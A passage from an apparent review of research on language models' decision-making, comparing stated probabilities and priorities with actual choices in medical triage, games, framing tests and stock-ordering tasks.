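A direct statistical test found that the models' actions contained information missing from their stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task. The improvement in predictions from using this information was clearly above zero in only eight, so some of the discrepancies are too small to matter in practice. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This fits the averages, but on the heart disease task, even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out enough information to improve predictions by about 10%. Recalibrating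 the stated probabilities did not fix the problem.

The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly shifted in an orderly way in nine combinations, and another six were compatible with the condition. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated it. Together, the results suggest that the stated probabilities guide the models' decisions but do not capture everything that affects them.

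A model can fail the first condition even if its stated probabilities are sincere, because the test assumes that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily because a missed disease would harm them more. Age also predicts heart disease, so the model's actions would carry extra information about who is ill, and it would fail. Yamin and colleagues restrict utility in this way deliberately, because utilities that could depend on every detail of a case could explain any behavior.

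A model can also act on its stated probabilities when they break the rules of probability. For example, if 40% of patients smoke, the overall probability of disease should equal 0.4 times the probability for smokers plus 0.6 times the probability for non-smokers. When the researchers checked such relationships, the models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor. The models that acted most consistently with their stated probabilities were not necessarily the ones whose probabilities best followed the rules.

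### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model might hold accurate information that it neither states nor uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for such information in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, whose internal numbers can be inspected. The models played repeated two-player games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to spot the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

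The researchers trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact about the game from the numbers inside the language model just before it chooses a move. They also asked the language model to state the same fact. The probes were more accurate than its answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method to read the internal numbers.

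To see whether the models used this information, the researchers ran 1,000 games against opponents who chose action A with a fixed but hidden probability. The prompt contained the payoffs and the opponent's past moves. A short calculation gives the better move for any belief about how often the opponent plays A. For example, if the opponent plays A 70% of the time, a move that earns 6 points against A and 1 against B has an expected payoff of 4.5.

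In about 95% of games, choosing the best move for the decoded belief earned more than the models' own play. Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, about what it would earn by choosing the better move two-thirds of the time. Its decoded beliefs were accurate enough to provide 96.2% of the possible improvement. Its stated beliefs would also have supported better play than it achieved.

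The 95% figure makes the gap look larger than it is. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the two moves, so a model that gave the better move a 99% probability would still earn slightly less than a player who always chose it. They report that the gap remains when they count only each model's most likely move.

Many of the games also required no belief about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so in about half the games one move was better whatever the opponent did. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that plays A in this game has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Part of the shortfall came from the models' strong preference for the move labeled A, which persisted when the researchers rearranged the labels.

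The prompt also made the models reply with a single letter, which left no room to calculate. The gap mostly disappeared for the newer GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but returned in games with three. These results concern beliefs about an opponent, not failures to follow a known good strategy over repeated choices.

Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' internal numbers to push them toward a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, the models' play shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more than altering the internal numbers did, but it did not reliably improve their payoffs.

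In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that written text changed a model's choices far more often than internal changes did. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, where it had to collect a key and open a door. Partway through its reasoning, they inserted a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. Pushing the model's internal numbers toward a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. If one written sentence can redirect a nearly settled choice, a probability written just before an action may do so too, which is a good reason to obtain the probability and the action separately.

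Okcu and colleagues measure the belief–action gap as regret, the expected value that the model loses by not choosing the best action, calculated under its decoded belief. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, and the probe identified the model's exact position 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on its information without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

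This depends on knowing how much the model values each position, which the researchers inferred from its moves. Their estimates predicted 45.2% of new moves after reasoning but only 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The "before" estimates are so unreliable that much of the apparent gap may come from errors in them.

Other results from the grid do not depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved in that direction. The researchers also recorded 161 moments when the model's preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one during its reasoning. In 66 of them, all six of its reports about its surroundings were correct both before and after the change. In those 66 cases, the model had not lost the information it needed, at least for the facts those reports covered.

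### What a stated belief shows

Pal and colleagues think both explanations contribute to the gap. Llama's contradictory results under challenge favor the view that the measured number was not the model's belief, since changing the measure nearly reversed the conclusion. The clinical results also favor this view, because the actions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. The wall collisions favor the view that models sometimes ignore what they know, because misreporting cannot explain why a model would report correctly and then make the wrong move.

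For some purposes, the dispute doesn't need to be settled. Sobotka and colleagues point out that their comparison of payoffs holds whether or not the decoded number drives the model's choices. The choice was poor either way, because the information was available and would have supported better play.

Smolin and Wilder included newer models than Pal and colleagues did, and their results for the most capable ones are considerably more favorable. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying a hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely the event was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill.

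If a model has a single belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder call this number z and assume that the probability of acting rises with it:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z), with β > 0.

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, and the model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equals −α/β. That value of z is the model's actual threshold, which may differ from the one in its instructions.

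They estimated the hidden number z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of responses in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number to the formula did not improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the other responses combined. For weaker models, stated probabilities were worse predictors, and the decisions were harder to predict by any method.

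This suggests a third explanation for some contradictions. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet that wins two points if it happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33%. If the model accepts similar bets when it states 80% and rejects them when it states 40%, its choices still follow its belief, but its threshold for accepting them is around 70%. Weaker models often had a higher threshold when a decision was presented as a bet, which might reflect risk aversion.

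A model with such a threshold counts as coherent in the main analysis, because the formula learns each threshold from the model's own behavior. A high score in that analysis therefore shows that a belief guides the model's choices, which may still be poor. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder used the threshold implied by the instructions and predicted decisions for wordings or subject areas the formula had not been fitted to. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

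Some of the improvement over earlier studies may come from the prompts, which asked for reasoning before every answer, whereas Sobotka and colleagues required a single letter. The cases also involved only one-time decisions about a yes-or-no question. When a capable model reasons first, its stated probability is now a good guide to what it will do on such decisions. With a weaker model, or one that must answer immediately, an operator should check that its actions match its stated probabilities before relying on them.

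The check also affects how to correct a poor decision. If the stated probability is sound and the model uses the wrong threshold, a program can calculate a better choice from that probability. But if the model's actions reflect evidence that its stated probability leaves out, as they may have for heart disease, replacing its choice with the calculated one would discard that evidence.

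## Unstated priorities in emergency triage and other decisions

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot and ask whether to go to the emergency department rarely say how bad each error would be. Unless the model asks, it has to weigh the two errors itself. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance of an emergency and advises waiting. Waiting is the better choice only if a missed emergency is less than four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, so the model has acted as if this were true. A patient who considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad should go at any probability above 2%. For that patient, the advice has a regret equivalent to 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 unnecessary visits, even if the 20% estimate is exactly right.

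A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a worried parent may reasonably want different trade-offs, so no single ratio suits everyone. But if the model gives only a recommendation, none of them can tell which trade-off it made.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 960 descriptions of patients (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians had written two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers made 16 variants of each version, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours,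 or go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians decided which answers were acceptable. For 64 of the patient descriptions, the only acceptable answer was to go to the emergency department. For 33 of those 64 (52%), ChatGPT Health's answer was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The 64 descriptions came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool missed 28 of the 32 asthma emergencies but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis emergencies. In an additional test, it missed none of 128 descriptions of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects 32 variations of one asthma case, and is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

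In its explanations of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The recommendation alone doesn't show whether it judged an emergency unlikely or judged the risk substantial but not high enough to justify a hospital visit.

Other results are mixed evidence about the tool's priorities. In 384 borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, the tool chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. But it also sent 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home to a doctor, which it would not have done if its only priority were saving medical resources. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it tended to choose the middle of the scale.

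OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals.

### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused these cases to separate models' probability estimates from how their decisions weigh errors. In one conversation, a model read a patient description, such as one of a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once without pain, and gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, it answered yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. Neither prompt specified how serious each kind of error would be.

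In further conversations, the researchers repeated the yes-or-no question and specified how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit. Each conversation used one of seven ratios, from 100 times less serious to 100 times more serious. They tested GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health used at the time of the original test, the larger GPT-5.4, two Claude 5 models (Fable and Sonnet) and two DeepSeek V4 models (Pro and Flash). Each model ran at three reasoning levels, giving 18 configurations.

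The following invented cases show how choices reveal a cost ratio.

| Invented patient | Stated probability of an emergency | Sent to hospital, no costs given | Sent to hospital, missed emergency 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | No | No |
| B | 12% | No | No |
| C | 20% | No | Yes |
| D | 35% | No | Yes |
| E | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| F | 90% | Yes | Yes |

When the prompt doesn't say how bad each error is, this model's threshold for sending a patient to hospital lies between 35% and 60%. A threshold of t implies that a missed emergency is (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which here gives a ratio between 0.7 and 1.9. When the prompt sets the ratio at 10, the threshold should fall to 9.1%, and every patient except A should go to hospital. The model still doesn't send B. Its threshold falls only to between 12% and 20%, which implies a ratio between 4 and 7.3.

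Real choices are less tidy, because a model may send one patient at 30% and hold back another at 40%. The researchers therefore fit a curve in which the chance of sending a patient rises smoothly with the stated probability p. In the usual form of this model,

log-odds of sending the patient = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP,

where c_FN is the cost of a missed emergency and c_FP that of an unnecessary visit. The right-hand side is zero at the decision threshold, where the model is equally likely to give either answer. Only the ratio of the costs has a meaning as a priority, because their overall size measures how consistently the model chooses. If both costs are 2, the threshold is 50% and the model sends a patient at 60% about 60% of the time. If both are 20, the threshold is the same but it sends such a patient 98% of the time.

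The recovered ratio also depends on the stated probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most of the models. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance of an emergency to patients of whom only 5% have one, and it sends everyone it rates at 20% or higher. The method gives a ratio of 4, but the same choices based on the true risk would imply a ratio of 19. A model may therefore seem to put a low priority on safety partly because it overestimates the risk.

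### How much the priorities explain

The main comparison excluded the 384 borderline cases, leaving 576, of which 64 were emergencies. On these, ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. When Yamin and colleagues ranked the cases by the models' stated probabilities, the AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, so the models were very good at telling which patients were at greater risk. Without being told what to prioritize, other models in the comparison caught 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

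They conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure could come from an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary visits, rather than from poor medical judgment. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without recommending more unnecessary visits.

This explanation may not fully account for that improvement, because a lower threshold usually catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. Here one improved without the other getting worse, which suggests that the new prompt also made the model's choices fit its own ranking of patients better.

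Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden threshold does not explain the whole shortfall. Even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. The published figures are enough to confirm this. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of emergencies caught against the false-alarm rate, and this curve never falls. If the curve is at 48% when the false-alarm rate is 10%, it is at most 48% over the first tenth of its width and at most 100% over the rest. The area is then at most 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.948, and it reaches that only if the slightest further drop in the threshold catches every remaining emergency. ChatGPT Health's choices therefore can't come from applying one threshold to a ranking as good as those of the tested models.

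The individual errors support the same conclusion. According to the supplement to the original paper, the tool sent about 50 patients to hospital unnecessarily. Of these, 35 needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, and 15 were borderline between that and an appointment within weeks. Yet the tool did not send 28 of the 32 patients with asthma, so it must have either underrated the asthma cases relative to some less urgent ones or applied different standards to different illnesses.

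The second caveat is that the researchers could not reproduce the product, because the version originally tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable stand-in because its answers matched the published ones more closely than any other model's did, but the product's instructions may have led it to weigh errors differently.

The question also changed, from four options to two. If the tool favored the middle of the scale, removing the middle options would help even if its priorities stayed the same. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) investigates the multiple-choice format as a source of triage failures. The fairest test of stated priorities therefore compares the yes-or-no question with and without costs, rather than comparing either version with the original product.

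The high AUROCs also rest on narrow evidence, since all 64 emergencies are variations on the same two scenarios. Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies, and counted the borderline cases as emergencies. The four models in the main comparison then had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94, which is still good but leaves more room for errors of medical judgment.

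### Following a stated cost ratio

Across the same 1,248 cases, the models' default priorities moderately to strongly favored safety. This fits poorly with the idea that ChatGPT Health inherited a preference for saving resources from its underlying model. The preference could instead have come from the product's instructions or its answer options. GPT-5-mini may also have understated the risks. If so, it could send few patients to hospital and still appear to favor safety when judged by its own probabilities.

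Default priorities varied with the model and also with how much it reasoned, so an operator who changes only the reasoning setting may unknowingly change the trade-off. Stating a ratio gave the operator some control, though not equally for every model:

- GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also did so when they could reason. Without reasoning, their thresholds stayed low and barely moved, whatever the prompt asked for.
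- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was 0.1 or 100.

A muted response can matter a great deal at the extremes. If a hospital asks for a ratio of 100, the model should send anyone with at least a 1% chance of an emergency. A model that behaves as if the ratio were 20 holds back patients below 4.8%. For a patient at 4%, the hospital would put the expected cost of waiting at 4 and that of going at 0.96. (These figures are illustrative, and the study does not attribute a ratio of 20 to any model.)

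These models responded much better than the RiskEval models, which barely reacted to the penalty for a wrong answer, but the triage prompt gave them more help. Yamin and colleagues describe their instructions as ordinary language that a clinical service might use, but the printed example includes a numerical cost for each error, a reference to training in decision analysis and an instruction to make the choice with the lowest expected cost. A nurse's instruction to "err on the side of caution" might work less well. Giving the threshold itself, such as 0.09, worked about as well as giving the costs.

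In most configurations, 80% to 100% of the model's choices were consistent with its stated probabilities and a single recovered ratio. This supports using the ratio to summarize the model's behavior, but the remaining choices could still include the most dangerous errors.

### Dividing a loss between beliefs and priorities

When a model makes poor decisions, its operator needs to know whether to correct its probabilities or its priorities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each correction would help. They first infer the model's priorities, expressed as costs, from its choices. They then calculate what a perfectly consistent decision-maker would do with the model's probabilities and the user's priorities, or with reference probabilities and the model's priorities.

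In the invented cases below, the user considers a missed disease four times as bad as a false alarm, so the model should diagnose the disease when its probability is above 20%. The model's choices imply a threshold of 33%, which would be right if a missed disease were only twice as bad as a false alarm.

| Invented patient | Model's probability | Reference probability | Model's choice | With the user's costs | With the reference probability | With both |
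|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | Clear | Diagnose | Clear | Diagnose |
| B | 15% | 40% | Clear | Clear | Diagnose | Diagnose |
| C | 15% | 30% | Clear | Clear | Clear | Diagnose |

The model's priorities caused the wrong choice for patient A, and its belief caused the wrong choice for patient B. Fixing the choice for patient C requires correcting both. The researchers add up the losses over all patients, using the true diagnoses and how serious the user considers each error, and compare the total before and after each correction. Because of cases like C, the reductions in loss from making each correction alone may not add up to the reduction from making both.

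The study tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on the same heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying cases used to test sincere beliefs in the previous section. The models could diagnose a patient, clear the patient or defer, so the researchers also estimated a penalty for deferring. The table shows how often each model's choices matched the ones implied by its probabilities and a set of penalties. The first column uses the penalties the model reported when asked. The other columns use penalties inferred from its choices under three prompts.

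| | Costs the model reported | Recovered, ordinary prompt | Recovered, prompt included the model's own probability | Recovered, prompt stated the costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

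Asking a model about its priorities is therefore a poor way to learn them. The models generally said they weighed missed diseases much more heavily, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general hardly helped. The comparison somewhat favors the weights inferred from the models' choices, because the researchers fitted those weights to the same choices used to score them.

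A good fit can also reveal little about a model's priorities. In some settings, models given the ordinary prompt almost always deferred. A deferral cost near zero predicts this behavior very well, but the model then makes too few diagnoses to show how it weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

When the prompt told the model which costs to use, the recovered ratios usually moved toward those costs, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target. Its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often. The better results in the triage study may be due to its newer models and simpler choice between two actions.

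The researchers then checked their estimates against the results of correcting a model through its prompt. For costs, the predicted and actual savings had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they replaced the user's costs with those the model seemed to adopt, which suggests that the predictions failed mainly because models did not fully adopt the stated costs. But the researchers inferred the adopted costs from the corrected choices, so the 0.91 measures how well the method describes choices already made, not how well it predicts them.

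Supplying better probabilities did not tend to help most in the cases where the predicted benefit was largest, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual benefit. Putting a probability in the prompt also made models defer less, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. Once the researchers accounted for this change in priorities, the correlation was 0.75. An operator who adds a risk score to a prompt may therefore change how the model weighs errors as well as its estimate of the risk.

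The recovered costs hardly changed when the researchers added random noise to the stated probabilities. But that check doesn't cover stated probabilities that consistently omit something the model uses to decide. The earlier belief tests suggest this was a problem on the heart disease cases.

### Attitudes to risk across tasks

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that is cautious in one setting is also cautious in others. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind and obstacles, assigned patients an urgency level and divided money among investments of varying risk. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their actions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

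The researchers fit a curve that gives the average action at each level of perceived danger, and use its average height as the measure of risk attitude. A model whose actions fall steadily from 4 at no danger to 2 at maximum danger would score 3. This distinguishes a model that takes a risk because it perceives little danger from one that perceives the danger and takes the risk anyway.

Five of the six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max) ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The paper reports perfect agreement between the rankings (Kendall's W of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1), but this excludes Grok 4. Including it lowers W to 0.62, which is weak evidence of a general trait given only six models and three tasks. How strongly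 a model reacted to rising danger also varied by task.

The drone scores may partly reflect navigation skill, because the measure of caution was the ratio of course corrections to forward moves. The models also rated the danger only after the flight, so a crash could have raised the rating. In the triage task, the scoring penalized undertreatment more heavily, so the priorities were not entirely unstated.

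The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to training that averages over human feedback. But six people chosen at random from the 100 would usually cover a narrower range than the full group, and the study did not compare models before and after such training. According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), a related paper by the same group made that comparison, and lead researcher Eric Jing Du reports significant differences. Experts who read records of the models' decisions without knowing which model had made them often misjudged how risky the models were.

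Newer models may differ less in this respect. Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that the leading models of 2026 were more consistent and closer to risk neutral than older ones, apparently because they more often chose the option with the highest expected value. This makes their choices easier to predict when the prompt gives the value of each outcome. But if a triage question doesn't give these values, a risk-neutral model still has to decide how many wasted trips are as bad as one missed emergency.

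## Different choices for equivalent descriptions

A model's priorities should not depend on how a prompt phrases the facts. If it recommends a hospital visit when told there is a 20% chance of an emergency, it should also recommend one when told there is an 80% chance of no emergency. In a paired test, the tester changes only something that should not affect the choice, such as the wording, the order of the options or the presence of an option nobody should pick, and counts how often the choice reverses. Unlike a regret calculation, this does not require knowing the model's utilities.

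### What a reversal proves

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) adapts a pair of equivalent descriptions that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. In one version, the safe option saves 200 people for certain, and the risky option has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600. In the other, 400 people die for certain under the safe option, and there is a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies under the risky option.

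Suppose a model picks the safe option in the first version and the risky one in the second. Both versions describe the same outcomes, so a fixed preference for either option can't justify both choices. The reversal doesn't show which choice was worse, and the model may also be indifferent between the options. Both save 200 people on average, so a model that ranks options only by that average loses nothing by switching.

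The reversal may also be due to chance, because models usually generate text partly at random. If a model picks the safe option 70% of the time under either wording, a single run of each will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Testers therefore need to run each version many times and compare the rates. With 120 runs per wording, this model's two rates would differ by more than 12 points only about one time in 20.

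### Admissions decisions in BiasBuster

An early large test, BiasBuster, comes from Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*. Its 13,465 prompts ask a model to judge applicants to a university:

- 5,449 test anchoring, meaning whether a model's earlier decisions sway its later ones.
- 2,016 test for a preference for the familiar option (status quo bias) or for options listed first (primacy).
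- 3,000 test framing, by asking whether the model would admit or reject a student.
- 3,000 test group attribution, by changing only a student's gender and asking about mathematical ability.

GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether it would admit them and 78.0% when asked whether it would reject them. GPT-3.5 shifted the other way, from 68.5% to 52.0%. If GPT-4 gave plain yes-or-no answers, most of its answers to both questions were "no". A tendency to answer "no" could therefore produce the 40.5-point gap even if its assessment of the students stayed the same. Warning GPT-4 about cognitive bias widened the gap to 47 points, but having it first rewrite the prompt to remove anything that might bias a reader narrowed the gap to 1 point.

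The status quo test is harder to interpret because it described one candidate as a former summer intern, which is relevant information. Every model except GPT-4 chose this candidate less often when the prompt mentioned the internship, the opposite of the human bias toward the status quo.

The models also favored students listed early, even though every student appeared in every position. Order seems to matter less in newer models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models answered each question 33 times, with the options in both orders. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of model-question pairs, and being listed first added only 2.1 points to an option's share. GPT-5 mini was an exception in follow-up questions, favoring the first option by 15.8 points in one format and the last by 23.3 points in another.

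### Gains and losses in newer tests

Chandramouli and Gernand tested the disease pair and three similar pairs about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In some runs, the models could read up to four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. For the runs without cards, the table shows how often the models chose the safe option and how many percentage points lower that rate was under the loss wording.

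| | Safe choices, gain → loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% → 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% → 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% → 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

With 120 runs per wording, the gaps in the runs without cards are too large to be due to chance. The smaller gaps with cards are harder to interpret. Most of the cards' content counted against the risky option, and four of the models already chose the safe option almost every time under the gain wording. For those models, any extra reason to choose the safe option would narrow the gap, even if they remained just as sensitive to wording. Testing cards that favor the risky option would help check this.

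The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues' (2026) comparison of 20 models, in which this kind of wording swayed conversational models but not reasoning models.

Advice may be more sensitive to wording than these choices suggest. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each gave either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

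Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. This is less serious than a full reversal, but it could still determine whether someone starts a treatment. Three of the models also answered each prompt three times, and their answers differed much more between wordings than between repeats. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, so most of the changes came from how the prompt expressed the probability.

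### Evidence on either side of a cutoff

The two versions in McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, are nearly equivalent. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost identical evidence.

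The models read about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. One question was whether a new patient was more likely to recover on Drug A, and another was which drug to recommend. The researchers varied only the p-value and ran each version 100 times on 12 models, then added the reasoning model o3-mini. The table shows how many times out of 100 some of these models favored Drug A.

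| | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
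| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |

A sudden switch isn't always a mistake, since any decision threshold separates some nearly identical cases. But if nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051. The prompt mentions no difference in price or side effects, so Drug A should be recommended whenever this probability is above 50%, and both figures are far above that.

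The other plausible answer to the advice question was that the drugs do not differ. If the 8-point difference is real and doctors then gave each drug to half their patients, about 4 fewer patients per 100 would recover than if everyone took Drug A.

The researchers added an American Statistical Association principle that warns against relying only on a p-value threshold. This often made the predictions worse. At p = 0.051, GPT-4o mini's count for Drug A fell from 99 to 13. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped favoring Drug A even at p = 0.01, so it gave the same unhelpful answer on both sides of the cutoff and would have passed a paired test. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

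### Decoys and stock orders

Another paired test adds an irrelevant option. Suppose one job candidate has eight years' experience and a test score of 70, and another has four years and a score of 90. A third, with three years and a score of 85, is worse than the second on both counts but beats the first on the test. Nobody should hire the third candidate, called a decoy, but adding it may make the second look better. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applied this test to language models, following a 1982 experiment on people.

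*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that decoys shifted the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the effect depended on the job and on the decoy's qualities. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found both attraction, where a decoy makes a model more likely to choose the option that beats it, and repulsion, where the decoy makes that choice less likely. None of these studies tested a 2026 model.

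A model could pass all these tests by ignoring the details of the prompt, so testers also need changes that should affect the choice. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) provides one. A shopkeeper orders stock before knowing demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and unsold units are worthless. An extra unit is worth ordering as long as 12 francs times its chance of selling is at least its cost. If a unit costs 3 francs, that chance must be at least 25%, so the best order is about 225. If it costs 9 francs, the chance must be at least 75%, so the best order is about 75.

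| Average order | Unit cost 3 (best: 225) | Unit cost 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an earlier study | 177 | 134 |

Tripling the cost only reduced GPT-4's order from 182 to 175. At the lower cost, its order earns an average of 979 francs, close to the 1,017 that the best order earns. At the higher cost, its order loses an average of 84 francs, while the best order earns 114.

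The usual explanation for human errors is that people start from average demand, about 150, and adjust too little. That would put the order between 75 and 150 when the unit cost is 9, but all three models ordered more than 150. When the researchers supplied the formula, GPT-4o's orders became almost perfect, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the errors come from the models' architecture rather than gaps in knowledge.

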